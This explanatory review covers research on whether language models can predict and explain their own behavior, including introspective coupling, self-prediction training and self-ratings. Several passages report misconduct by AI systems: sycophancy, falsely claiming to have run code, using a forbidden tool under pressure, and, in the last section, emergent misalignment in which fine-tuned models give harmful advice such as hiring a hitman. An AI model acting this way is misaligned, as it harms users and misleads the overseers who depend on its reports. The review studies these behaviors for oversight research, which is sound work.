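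Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues grant that an outside observer could not recover a simulated response from the prompt alone. But they point out that the model gets the property it predicts from an ordinary computation of its response, and needs no representation of that computation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes a similar view. It attributes the advantage in self-prediction to a model's access to its own learned concepts, and does not treat that advantage as evidence that the model is aware of how it processes information.

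Longer responses could provide a better test. One critic argued that a model with a general picture of itself should be able to predict, without writing the review, that it would pan a slasher film, just as a person who hates the genre could. The models failed to predict the sentiment of their film reviews, which suggests that they lacked such a picture or could not use it. For short responses, a developer can run the prompt and read the result. Self-reports would be most useful for behavior that is hard to test this way, but the mechanism that best explains these results seems least suited to predicting that behavior.

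### Random labels as first and second words

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested whether a model could learn to predict itself without self-prediction training. Using 500 questions from Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use one of 50 randomly generated labels as the first or second word of each response. They then asked it questions it had not seen in training, such as "What will my first word likely be?" They restricted its answers to the 50 labels, so a random guess would be right 2% of the time.

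After fine-tuning, the model learned to name the labels. A generic prior about AI assistants can't explain this, because it wouldn't predict which random label belongs to which question. This design rules out that explanation better than the imitation of Claude does, because Claude responds like an ordinary assistant.

But the training data contained every answer. Fine-tuning had taught the model to produce a certain label after a certain prompt, and the self-prediction question concerned the same prompt. The model could name its first word correctly just by ignoring the question and responding to the prompt as usual. Restricting the output made this even easier by blocking almost every other response. The second word was slightly harder to predict, but the label linked to the prompt was still one of only 50 permitted answers. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model learns to associate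 its answers to prompts with questions about those answers, and they propose this as an explanation for the introspective abilities of current models.

Whether that counts as self-knowledge depends on the definition. Naphade and colleagues write π(a|s) for the probability that a model produces output a after text s. They call a model f-introspective if it can accurately compute

f(π(a|s), s)

directly, without first writing out its response. Here f can be any property, such as the second word. This definition says nothing about how the model came to know the answer, so a learned association qualifies. Binder and colleagues require more. For them, a model knows a fact by introspection only if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger second model with the same training data does not. A second model with access to the 500 questions and their labels could simply look up the answers, so the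 random-label result fails this test.

Learned association is therefore enough to explain the random labels, but it can't fully explain the imitation experiment. GPT-4o predicted "h" for a list that it now continued with "China", a pairing it could not have learned from Claude's responses. It learned to extract letters in the first stage and learned new responses in the second, and it had to combine the two on an unseen prompt.

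As a control, the experimenter could ask the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B what another assistant's first word would be. If it gave the same random labels, it would have learned which label goes with each question, but not that the label describes its own behavior.

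## Explanations trained on old behavior that follow new behavior

Binder and colleagues finished teaching GPT-4o to predict itself before they changed its responses. But in practice, training a model to explain its behavior also changes that behavior, so the correct explanations in the training data go out of date while the model is still learning from them. In the essay *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li writes that a developer can either keep regenerating the explanations during training or use the original ones and hope that the behavior doesn't shift too far.

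In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a fixed set of explanations of its original behavior. The model's explanations ended up fitting its current behavior better than its original behavior. The researchers call this introspective coupling. It appears only under some conditions, which they have not fully worked out.

### The task and the training objective

The task comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025). They planted hints in multiple-choice questions and trained models to explain how the answer would change without the hint. Qwen3-8B explained its own answers with 83.4% accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same explanations of Qwen, reached 58.1%, and Qwen without the explanation training reached 8.9%. But Li and colleagues scored every explanation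 against Qwen's behavior before that training. They acknowledge in a footnote that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, since the training changes the model giving the explanations.

Suppose a question asks for the first US president, with Washington as option A and Adams as option B, and ends with "Hint: B". Qwen answers B with the hint and A when the researchers remove it. The correct explanation is therefore that removing the hint would change the answer to A. The researchers record this explanation as the training label, and later count an explanation as a match only if it correctly states both that the answer would change and what it would change to.

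Now suppose that training makes Qwen resist this hint, so that it answers A either way. The label is now wrong, because it still describes an answer that changes. If Qwen reports that its answer would change to A, its explanation matches its old behavior. If it reports that its answer would stay the same, its explanation matches its new behavior, even though its training data contains the opposite explanation.

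The training minimizes a sum of two terms:

loss = −E[log p(e | q)] + λ E[KL(p0(· | x), p(· | x))]

Here p stands for the output probabilities of the model being trained, p0 for those of the original model, and E for an average over the training data.

- In the first term, q is a question about the effect of a cue, such as the hint, and e is the label made from the original model's behavior. The term shrinks as the model gives the label a higher probability.
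- In the second term, x is an ordinary question from the task. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when the current model responds exactly as the original did.
- The weight λ sets how strongly the second term holds the model's behavior in place. At λ = 0 the model learns the explanations and its behavior is free to drift.

The first term pulls the model's explanations toward its old behavior, and the second pulls its behavior in the same direction. Neither term contains information about the model's new behavior.

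Guo and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three tasks. Besides the hint task, there was one on judging the morality of quarrels that people had described on Reddit and one on deciding whether to refuse requests. In the refusal task, Qwen is more likely to refuse if the user is given a role in a children's homework program, and more likely to comply if the user is described as a certified sex-education teacher.

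### Which behavior the explanations fit

With the penalty on behavior, Qwen's explanations on the hint task matched its current behavior about 88% of the time and its original behavior 78.5% of the time. Without explanation training, they matched only 14% to 18% of the time across the three tasks, even with a few worked examples in the prompt. The gap between 88% and 78.5% comes entirely from items where the model's behavior changed, so that the label made from the original model no longer fits the current one. The last column shows how often the explanation matched current behavior on those items.

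| Task | Cue | Items in the dataset | Sided with current behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints | Suggested answer after a multiple-choice question | 14,042 | 79% |
| Moral judgments | System prompt that introduces the story as a Reddit post | 24,966 | 82% |
| Refusals | System prompt that gives the user a role | 25,810 | 63% |

The result for refusals is the weakest. A response either refuses or complies, so there are few possible explanations, and even a guess would often fit the current behavior. The data also contained almost no cases where removing the cue turned a compliant response into a refusal, so the model never learned to report that kind of change. Guo and colleagues list this as a general limitation, because if a cue nearly always has the same effect, the model can fit the labels by giving the same explanation every time.

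Qwen did not do that on the hint task. It scored above 88% both at recognizing answers that would change and at recognizing answers that would not.

The shifted model's behavior had not become easier to explain, either. The researchers trained a copy of the original Qwen on the shifted model's behavior and explanations, and the copy's explanations matched that behavior only 78.5% of the time. The shifted model's own explanations matched it about 10 points more often, although that model had never seen labels made from its new behavior. The copy's behavior had also drifted during training, and its explanations fit its own new behavior better than the behavior in its labels. So the copy probably fell short because its explanations had become tied to its own answers, as the first model's had, and not because the material was hard.

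Because the rival is a near-copy, this is better evidence than Binder and colleagues had for their imitation experiment. On the hint task, Guo and colleagues found the effect in four models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3 models with 4 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

Without the penalty, the result reversed, and Qwen's explanations fit its original behavior better than its current behavior. Its behavior changed sharply within the first 1,000 training steps, almost entirely in how it answered when the hint was present. Its answers with and without the hint both matched the original ones on only about 54% of questions, compared with about 86% under the penalty. The two runs used the same labels and starting model and differed only in how far the behavior could drift.

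### When tracking appears

Guo and colleagues varied the penalty weight λ on the hint task. The explanations fit current behavior better than original behavior at λ values of about 0.005 and above. The match between current and original behavior rose over the same range.

They propose that whether the explanations follow the new behavior depends on how often the labels are right about the current model. This is plausible. If most labels are still right, a model can fit them well by working out its own answers, and it will do the same on questions where its answers have changed. If many are wrong, its own answers predict the labels poorly, so it does better to learn the original behavior separately.

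But a strong penalty both keeps the model close to its original behavior and keeps the labels correct, so the first experiment couldn't separate the two effects. In a second experiment, the researchers made new labels at every training step. A fixed share of them described the model's current behavior, and the rest gave a randomly chosen wrong answer. The explanations tracked the current behavior when at least 70% of the labels were right. At 60% or less, they fit neither the current nor the original behavior well. The model's behavior matched the original on only about half the questions throughout, so tracking did not require the model to stay close to its original behavior.

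The 70% threshold depends on the conditions of this experiment. The wrong labels were random, whereas outdated labels are wrong in a consistent way that a model can learn, because they correctly describe an earlier model. The researchers also had to use a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) five times their usual one, because at the usual rate even many wrong labels did little damage.

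#### Labels from another model

The labels can come from a different model. Guo and colleagues replaced a growing share of Qwen's labels with labels from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used the penalty to keep Qwen's behavior close to the original Qwen's. The two models' labels agree on only 53% of examples. Even when every label came from Llama, Qwen's explanations fit its own current behavior better than that of Llama or the original Qwen. However, accuracy fell from 88% with Qwen's labels to 69% with Llama's.

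That 69% is still higher than Qwen could have achieved by copying Llama's labels, because Qwen's behavior after this training matched Llama's only about 55% of the time. Qwen evidently learned from the labels what kind of answer to give, but based much of the content on its own behavior.

This result is hard to reconcile with the 70% threshold, because labels that are right about 55% of the time should have been too inaccurate to produce it. The lower learning rate may explain the discrepancy. If so, the threshold depends on the training settings, and a developer can't use it as a general rule.

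#### Evidence against the hypothesis

Guo and colleagues cite another experiment as evidence against this hypothesis. They trained Qwen at six learning rates, from 0.000005 to 0.0001. At higher rates, its behavior drifted further from the original, so more of the labels were out of date. Under the hypothesis, tracking should have weakened, but it became clearer. The explanations became less accurate about both the current and the original behavior, but accuracy about the original fell faster. At the lowest rate, where behavior drifted least, there was no tracking.

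Guo and colleagues suggest that large adjustments may lead the model to produce explanations through the same mechanisms it already uses for its answers, however far its behavior drifts, but they have not tested this. In the abstract of an earlier version, listed for the 2026 ICML conference, they wrote that coupling occurs "only when" the labels stay similar enough to the model's behavior. The current abstract leaves out "only", and this weaker claim fits the evidence better.

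Whether explanations track new behavior also depends on how much of the model is trained. Most of these experiments adjusted every weight. When the researchers trained LoRA adapters instead, tracking was absent at ranks up to 80, appeared at 96 and increased up to 256, the highest rank they tried. Behavior drifted at every rank, so the lack of tracking in smaller adapters was not due to a lack of behavior change. Many researchers use adapters of rank 64 or less, and the resulting models' explanations might lag behind their behavior in cases where training every weight would produce tracking.

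### New behavior without new explanations

In the experiments described so far, behavior drifted as a side effect of the explanation training. Developers also train models on other material, and Guo and colleagues tested whether explanations would follow the behavior changes caused by that training. They kept the explanation labels and the penalty for the original task and mixed in a second dataset that contained only behavior.

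#### Invented questions

The first such dataset consisted of nonsense questions in the same multiple-choice format. In one, the model had to pick the "microphase label" for a "sorvian crystal specimen" from four made-up words. No model could have learned the answers before the added training, so any consistent behavior on these questions had to come from that training.

After training on the answers alone, Qwen explained its behavior on these questions with 90.5% accuracy. A version with the same explanation training but no training on the invented questions explained that behavior only at chance. The comparison rules out a generic prior, but because the training data supplied the answers, Qwen could have learned to associate each answer with its question, as in Naphade and colleagues' experiment with random labels.

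The second result doesn't have this weakness. Qwen's explanations were 79.8% accurate on invented questions that had not appeared in training. Guo and colleagues caution that these questions have no right answer, so Qwen's unhinted answers are close to random, and it follows the hint when there is one. The hint names one of the four options at random, so it matches Qwen's unhinted answer about a quarter of the time. Always reporting a change would therefore be right in about 75% of cases.

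This doesn't explain the 79.8%, because a full match also requires naming the answer that Qwen would have given without the hint. Always reporting a change and guessing among the other three options would produce a full match only about 25% of the time. When asked for its unhinted answer, the untrained Qwen tended to give the hinted one, and it named the right answer 23.8% of the time. After training, Qwen could name its own arbitrary choice on a question it had never seen and recognize when the hint made no difference.

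Readers' objection to *Looking Inward* also applies here. Qwen could name its unhinted answer by answering the question and ignoring the hint, without representing itself at all. To report whether the answer would change, it would also have to compare that answer with the one it gives when the hint is present. The experiment shows that Qwen gets the content of its explanations from its current answers, but not that it represents those answers as its own.

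#### Four realistic mixtures

Guo and colleagues then combined explanation training with four kinds of data that are closer to what a developer might use.

| Task with explanation training | Added data | Character of the added data |
|---|---|---|
| Hints | WildChat | Real conversations between users and chatbots |
| Hints | Chat replies that GPT-4o had rewritten | Warmer and more empathetic, which tends to increase sycophancy |
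| Refusals | FineWeb | General text from the web |
| Refusals | Harmful requests with direct refusals | Blunter than Qwen's usual refusals, which are indirect and long-winded |

In all four mixtures, behavior on the original task drifted despite the penalty, and the explanations fit the new behavior better than the original behavior. A model given the same explanation training without the added data explained the new behavior less well in every mixture, so the added data changed the explanations as well as the behavior.

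Guo and colleagues see this as a way to monitor unintended changes during training with little extra work. For instance, if training a model to reply more warmly also makes it more likely to follow a user's hint, its explanations of how hints affect it should reflect the change without new labels. The developer would still have to know that hints were worth asking about, because each model was trained to explain its behavior on only one kind of question.

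The two models they checked mostly kept their general abilities. For the mixture of hints and WildChat, scores on standard benchmarks stayed within about two points, apart from a few modest gains. For refusals and FineWeb, scores fell by 6.7 points on a test of truthfulness and by about 5 points on a set of school mathematics problems.

### Do answers and explanations share a computation?

Tracking would be easy to understand if the model used some of the same internal steps to answer a question and to explain its answer. A change to those steps would then affect both. Guo and colleagues looked for such steps with activation patching, in which an experimenter copies activations from one run of a model into another:

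1. Take two prompts, one where removing the hint would change the answer and one where it wouldn't.
2. Run the model on one of them, but at a single layer and a single position within the hint, insert the activations from the other prompt.
3. Measure how far this moves the model's preference between possible answers.
4. Make the same replacement while the model is explaining itself, and measure how far it moves the preference between "would change" and "would not change".
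5. Repeat for every layer and position in the hint, and in both directions between the prompts.

If answers and explanations depend on the same activations, replacements that strongly affect one should strongly affect the other. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the model trained without it (whose explanations lagged), and 0.20 in the original Qwen.

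The low figure for the original Qwen means little, because that model could hardly explain its answers at all. The comparison with the unpenalized model is more informative. That model had learned to give explanations and had the same hints to read, but its explanations depended less on the activations behind its current answers. This would be expected if it had learned about its old behavior partly as a separate subject.

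A high correlation doesn't establish that one circuit produces both outputs. All the replacements were at the hint, which a model has to read for both tasks, so two separate computations that start from that reading would respond to many of the same replacements.

An explanation also depends on the answer without the hint, so Guo and colleagues ran a further test for a link between the two. They replaced activations at the last ten positions of the prompt, because there was no hint to patch. When they inserted activations from a "would change" prompt into a "would not change" prompt, the unhinted answer and the explanation changed together, but this did not happen in the reverse direction. The largest effects were about half as big as in the main test, and the researchers cannot explain the asymmetry. They note that this version is noisier because the two prompts don't share the words at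 those positions.

The patching evidence therefore supports shared computation mainly for reading the hint. It also comes from models trained to explain their behavior on this exact task. When Kocielnik and colleagues added the same steering direction during a questionnaire and during a gambling task, self-reports could still differ from behavior.

### Beyond hints

*Would this change your answer?* describes hint experiments as narrow because they involve one known cue and one kind of output. A developer usually wants to know why a model did something unexpected, when the cause could be anything in the prompt. The researchers collected surprising responses to everyday prompts, found prompt edits that did or did not change those responses, and trained models to predict the effect of each edit. Qwen3-8B predicted its own behavior no better than Llama-3.1-8B predicted it after training on the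 same data, and the reverse was also true. Li and colleagues had found a large advantage for self-explanation with the same two models in the hint task.

*Would this change your answer?* offers two possible reasons for the difference. The advantage may be fragile, or a model may first have to learn the general tendencies of the behavior it predicts, which takes more data when the questions are varied. A penalty like the one Guo and colleagues used kept Qwen's behavior nearly fixed but did not improve its predictions. The penalty would probably not help much if the predictions came mostly from general patterns that another model could learn equally well.

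Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested directly whether outdated labels do harm. They trained models on several kinds of questions about their own behavior, such as whether an edit would change an answer or how likely a feature was to appear in it. Periodically recomputing the labels from the current model made no significant difference compared with keeping the original model's labels. This supports the advice not to refresh labels, but it isn't independent evidence that explanations follow new behavior, because Zeng and colleagues expected their LoRA training to preserve most of the models' behavior, in which case few labels would have gone out of date. They also found no consistent advantage for a model explaining itself.

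A larger model gives a similar practical result. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate "observer" role, such as whether it had given in to a user's opinion or claimed to have run code it never ran. They made the labels from the original model and used additional training to keep its behavior close to the original. The probability that the observer rated a randomly chosen case of misconduct as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent case was 0.907 on conversations by the original model and 0.899 on conversations by the trained model, whose behavior had drifted somewhat.

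The observer was almost as accurate after the drift as before. But the observer could read each conversation before answering, and the averages combine cases where the old and new behavior differ with cases where they match. An observer that had learned to recognize misconduct in a transcript could score equally well on both models without tracking any change in itself.

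## How training in self-prediction changes the behavior being predicted

Training a model on a record of its own behavior changes that behavior, so the record goes out of date. Guo and colleagues found that explanations can still match the current behavior, at least under some conditions. Blandfort and Pawar had the same problem when they trained models to report rates, and their results are harder to interpret and less encouraging.

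### One round and a fixed point

Call the original model M0. One round of training measures M0's behavior and uses the measurements as the correct answers in fine-tuning:

M1 = finetune(M0, behavior(M0))

If M1 learns these answers perfectly, it will predict behavior(M0). But a correct self-report would describe behavior(M1), which matches behavior(M0) only if the training did not change the behavior.

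One possible repair is to measure M1, go back to M0 and train it again with the new measurements. Repeating this gives

M(k+1) = finetune(M0, behavior(Mk))

A fixed point is a model M* for which M* = finetune(M0, behavior(M*)). Training M0 on a record of M*'s behavior produces M* again, so the answers in the training data are true of the resulting model. That model may still have learned the answers badly, since a fixed point only guarantees that they are up to date.

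Whether repeated rounds of training reach a stable rate depends on why the behavior moves. Suppose M0 says "yes" to 80 of 100 questions, and one round of training on that recorded rate lowers it to 60. If training would have produced the same drop whatever rate was recorded, a second round with 60 as the correct answer again produces a model that says "yes" 60 times, so the training data now match the behavior. Suppose instead that each 10-point cut in the recorded rate raises the resulting rate by 2 points. Successive rounds then give 60, 64 and 63.2, and the rate settles near 63.3. If a 10-point change in the recorded rate moved the behavior by more than 10 points, the rate might never settle.

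Blandfort and Pawar report a single round, so their results can show how close that round comes to a fixed point, but not whether further rounds would come closer.

### How quickly the answers go out of date

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* directly measures how training changes the behavior being predicted. After training their model, the researchers drew five new responses to each of 120 training prompts and checked the old labels against them. Only 70% of the labels for behavior prediction and 34% of those for the oversight task still applied. When the prediction labels were compared with individual responses, 12% did not apply and another 10% applied only in part.

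Much of the change was in length. The median response shrank from 178 words to 140 on the prediction prompts and from 462 to 314 on the oversight prompts, and some responses shrank to a bare answer. Oversight labels failed on 48% of the short responses, against 16% of those of normal length. Sycophancy, a broader tendency, was more stable. Of 1,779 moral judgments in which the original model had not been sycophantic, only 1.7% became sycophantic. A label about the details of a response can evidently become inaccurate even when the general tendency barely changes.

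Zeng and colleagues refreshed their labels every 30 to 125 steps within a single training run, which is close to training in repeated rounds. Refreshing added 25% to 60% to the training time and had no significant benefit. But after about 250 steps, the model's responses had changed too little for the new labels to differ much, so the result is weak evidence about training that changes behavior more.

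Another option is to penalize changes in the behavior during training. *Would this change your answer?* found that applying such a penalty to 1% of the training samples was enough. A developer could then add self-explanation training after all other training and keep the behavior that the earlier stages had produced.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's statements about itself consistent with its responses. The current model generates both at each step, so there is no fixed record to go out of date, but training can improve consistency by changing either one. For example, a model that reports never giving in to pressure can become consistent by ceasing to give in. A developer may want that change, but it isn't evidence of self-knowledge. The method also has versions that adjust only the statements or only the behavior. Because both come from the same weights,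 training only the statements could still change the behavior.

### What Blandfort and Pawar trained

Blandfort and Pawar needed a behavior that general knowledge of AI assistants wouldn't predict. They used a set of questions from Anthropic in 151 categories, each about some behavior or attitude. In every category, "yes" expresses the behavior on some questions and "no" expresses it on others. For each category they computed an acquiescence gap:

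gap = a_yes − a_no

where a_yes is how often the model affirms the behavior when "yes" is the affirming answer, and a_no is how often it does so when "no" is. A model with a firm view has a gap near 0, because the wording makes no difference to it. One that says "yes" to everything has a gap of 1. Different models have similar raw rates of agreement, but their gaps barely correlate, so a generic prior is of little use here.

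The researchers made three kinds of training data from the models' own measured behavior:

| Training data | What the model sees | What it has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rates | Several example questions of one kind | How many of 100 such questions it would answer "yes" |
| Deviations | Several example questions of one kind | How many more or fewer times it would say "yes" than a typical language model |
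| Properties | A single prompt | A property of its response, such as the second word |

The example questions are given without their category name, so the model has to infer the category. For the deviations, "typical" means the average of a pool of other models, so the entire answer is specific to the model, whereas only a small part is in the rate data. The 30,000 property examples follow the method of Binder and colleagues. All the training used LoRA adapters, and the researchers held out whole categories for testing.

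### Which behavior Llama's predictions fit

The table gives the results of training on rates. Drift is the size of the change in the model's own gap. The other figures are correlations over 40 categories that were not in the training data, with a noise ceiling of about 0.98. Two columns keep Blandfort and Pawar's names because the meaning of those names matters.

| Model | Drift | Self-prediction before training | "Tuned vs. target" | "Tuned self" |
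|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.042 | −0.173 | 0.713 | 0.719 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.051 | 0.761 | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.117 | 0.762 | 0.949 | 0.851 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.269 | 0.463 | 0.736 | 0.934 |

Judging by the names and the caption, "tuned self" compares the trained model's predictions with its behavior after training, and "tuned vs. target" compares them with the old behavior that supplied the training answers. If that reading is right, Llama's predictions track the change in its behavior, since they fit the new behavior better than the old (0.934 against 0.736), while Qwen's predictions lag behind the change in its own.

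According to the accompanying text, however, accuracy against the training answers overstates self-knowledge, and Llama is an example of a model that partly describes its behavior before training. If the two column labels are swapped, the text is right about Llama, and Qwen is the model whose self-predictions track its current behavior.

According to a footnote, Llama's "tuned self" figure rests on a sample of only 100 behavior items, and the extra noise lowers the correlation. This is mixed evidence on whether the printed names are correct. A smaller sample would make sense for behavior that the researchers had to measure again after training, which supports the printed names. But the footnote is explaining a low correlation, and that description fits 0.736 much better than 0.934. The caption's phrase "tuned vs. base behavior" could also mean that the column compares the two sets of behavior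 with each other and doesn't involve predictions.

The appendix does not establish that Llama lags. Scoring its predictions again, against both sets of measurements, would show whether it does. For the deviation data, the comparison is explicitly with behavior measured after training. Llama's correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.84 and DeepSeek's from −0.12 to 0.58. Llama therefore learned to predict its new behavior fairly well from that data, but the results do not include how well the same predictions fit Llama's old behavior.

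If the disputed columns are the two prediction scores, in either order, the gap between them is larger for models that drifted more: 0.006 for DeepSeek, 0.007 for Gemma, 0.098 for Qwen and 0.198 for Llama. An experimenter who used only the old record would get Llama's accuracy wrong by about 0.2 but Gemma's about right, which is what Blandfort and Pawar mean when they say that Gemma nearly reached a fixed point in one round.

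They also write that a model's predictions come closer to the training answers when its behavior shifts less. DeepSeek doesn't fit this pattern, since it drifted least of the four models but ended with the lowest self-prediction score, about 0.72. Its training answers stayed nearly correct, but it learned them less well than the others did.

### When a model becomes more ordinary

Blandfort and Pawar next checked whether the training carried over to the nine evaluations in their main study. The best candidate was DiscrimEval, a test of discrimination in yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and parole. It compares how often a model decides in favor of a member of some demographic group with how often it does so for a 40-year-old white man. After training on rates, all four models' self-reports fit their measured discrimination better.

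But the average behavior of other models also became a better predictor of how three of the four models behaved, which means training had made these three more typical. The table subtracts this gain from the gain in self-report.

| Model and training data | Gain in self-report | Gain in other models' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rates | +0.218 | +0.126 | +0.092 |
| Gemma, rates | +0.408 | +0.119 | +0.289 |
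| Qwen, rates | +0.113 | +0.049 | +0.065 |
| DeepSeek, rates | +0.040 | −0.095 | +0.135 |
| Gemma, deviations | +0.635 | +0.232 | +0.403 |
| Llama, deviations | +0.135 | +0.027 | +0.108 |
| DeepSeek, deviations | −0.143 | −0.101 | −0.042 |

For Llama, more than half of the raw gain from the rate data disappeared. When the researchers trained Llama on properties of single responses, the whole gain disappeared.

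The remaining differences are weaker than they look in the table. In their full list of results, Blandfort and Pawar leave out DiscrimEval for Llama and Qwen because the measured behavior was too unreliable to score. DeepSeek's +0.135 is the negligible gain that grows because the model became less typical. That leaves Gemma, whose self-reports had no correlation with its behavior before training, but a correlation of 0.41 after training on rates and 0.64 after training on deviations. Typicality accounts for only about a third of each of these large gains.

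Averaged over the evaluations, no model's self-report correlation rose by more than 0.04, not even Gemma's. On sycophancy, Gemma's correlation fell from −0.11 to −0.34 after training on rates, so it tended to predict more caving on the subjects where it caved less. Llama's fell from 0 to −0.24, while DeepSeek's rose from 0.06 to 0.29.

Predictions made with the exact test items in view also changed little, again except for Gemma's. On PropensityBench, which puts a model under pressure to use a forbidden tool, Gemma's correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.72. Blandfort and Pawar write that Gemma's gain was confined to this evaluation, but their detailed results also show increases of 0.14 to 0.23 on the three others. The same kind of training lowered Llama's correlation on PropensityBench from 0.51 to −0.13, so a developer couldn't count on a gain like Gemma's.

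### Predicting a response and knowing a tendency

Training on the property data greatly improved the skill it was meant to teach, which is evidence that weak training did not cause these poor results. The table compares accuracy on single prompts from new categories with the average correlation between self-reported and measured rates.

| Model | Single-prompt accuracy | Constant-answer baseline | Self-report of rates |
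|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 43.2% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 42.6% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 38.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 38.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

Before training, Llama predicted its own behavior barely better than a baseline that always gives the same answer, and Qwen did worse than the baseline. After training, both were right more than 70% of the time. But Llama's reports of its general tendencies were no more accurate than before, and giving it the exact test items helped only slightly more than it had before training (0.45 to 0.50). Qwen's self-reports improved a little, and Gemma's got slightly worse.

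Blandfort and Pawar conclude that predicting a response and knowing a disposition are separate abilities, and that training at one level of abstraction improves performance only at that level. So a developer could not infer from a high score on questions about single responses that the model knows how often it lies or gives in.

The conclusion is plausible, but the two tests differ in subject matter as well as in whether the model predicts one response or many. The single-prompt test uses new categories from the same collection of questions as the training data, while the disposition test uses different evaluations, such as sycophancy. Models trained to predict their rates also learned to do so in new categories of the Anthropic questions but improved little elsewhere, even though both tests involved rates. Unfamiliar subject matter may therefore explain some of the failure in the table.

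### Where the information might be

Blandfort and Pawar conjecture that a single run contains information about the model's next response but not about its rates, which would explain the split. They label this an interpretation, not a finding. To teach a model to predict a response, fine-tuning only has to connect that information to the question, which would explain why the property data worked so well. The weights do determine a rate, but only running the model many times would reveal it, so a single run has no information about the rate for fine-tuning to connect to the question. Training can only make the model memorize a fact, such as that it says "yes" to 83 out of 100 questions of a certain kind, and that fact is useless for other kinds. This would also explain why the behavior drifts, since the same weights store the new facts and produce the responses.

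This view does not easily explain the results for the held-out categories, which a list of memorized rates would not cover. The models still predicted their gaps there with correlations of 0.7 or more. They may have extrapolated from similar categories. Or they may have worked out their answers to the example questions they were shown and roughly averaged them, which would be closer to self-simulation than to recall.

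Blandfort and Pawar also propose three conditions for improvement. There must be something model-specific to learn, safety training must not have taught the model to deny the behavior, and the outcome should depend on one response instead of a long interaction. They treat this as a hypothesis too, because they have only nine evaluations and the harmful behaviors tend to take many turns. Their evidence on denial is also inconsistent. They write that self-reports on PropensityBench remained uninformative after every round of training, but in their detailed results Llama's correlation rises from 0 to 0.35 after training on rates.

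They suggest several experiments that could test the explanation. In one, a model sees all the test items for a situation together and predicts the overall rate. This prediction is compared with the average of its answers when asked about each item separately. The model has the same information both times, so if models have trouble combining many responses into a rate, the single question should produce less accurate predictions. In another, the model writes out its response before it predicts. If its predictions improve, that would mean it can simulate itself but doesn't do so unprompted.

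A third experiment would test the models trained on rates and the models trained on properties on both tasks. The hypothesis predicts almost no transfer in either direction. Using the same questions for both tests would also remove the difference in subject matter that complicates the present comparison.

The most direct test requires access to a model's activations. The experimenter would record them while the model answers questions, then train a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the model's own rates from them. If the probe succeeds, the activations contained the information and the model failed to report it. If the probe fails, that would be weaker evidence that the information was absent, because the activations could contain the rates in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

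## Self-ratings when a model becomes harmful and is then corrected

When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on correct answers about themselves, the models' reports of their general tendencies barely improved. Yet some models can describe a new tendency without any such training. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to take risks in economic decisions, using examples that never described the pattern. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* quotes a sample exchange in which a model is asked how it would describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, and it answers "Risk-seeking". Other researchers got similar reports from models that had learned only a steering vector for risk-taking.

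Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models. After training on risky choices, Gemma-2-9B always gave answers that matched its trained behavior when asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A model trained to write insecure code gave matching answers 85% of the time when asked how secure its code was.

These reports only describe what the training examples had in common. It would be more surprising if a model could report a change that its training examples did not contain. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff tested this by asking models to rate themselves after narrow training had made them broadly harmful as a side effect. They then trained the models back toward normal behavior and asked again.

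### Emergent misalignment

A model is misaligned when its behavior goes against what its developers and users want. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws but no comments pointing them out. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%. In one example, a user said she had had enough of her husband, and the model suggested hiring a hitman.

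This spread from a narrow task to general behavior is called emergent misalignment. It did not appear on the standard questions when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the training answers matters more than their content.

The same kind of training doesn't always make a model harmful. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the rate depends on the dataset, the model and the training setup, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that stopping training early avoided the problem entirely in 71% of cases. Experimenters therefore have to measure harmfulness in every model rather than assume it from the data.

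Emergent misalignment suits a shift test because a generic prior can't explain why a model would call itself harmful.

### Three sizes of GPT-4.1

Vaugrante and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. They fine-tuned one copy of each on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. They then corrected each harmful model by training it on the trivia questions with right answers, or on coding tasks with secure code. Including the three originals, there were 15 models. None of the training examples asked a model to rate itself.

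To measure harmfulness, the researchers gave each model 320 prompts that invited things like stereotypes, insults or advice on committing crimes. They drew ten responses to each prompt, had GPT-4.1 score them from 1 (entirely harmless) to 5 (severely harmful), and kept only the worst response per prompt. They measured stated intentions with hypothetical choices, such as whether to avoid causing harm as a side effect or accept it when it serves the model's goals.

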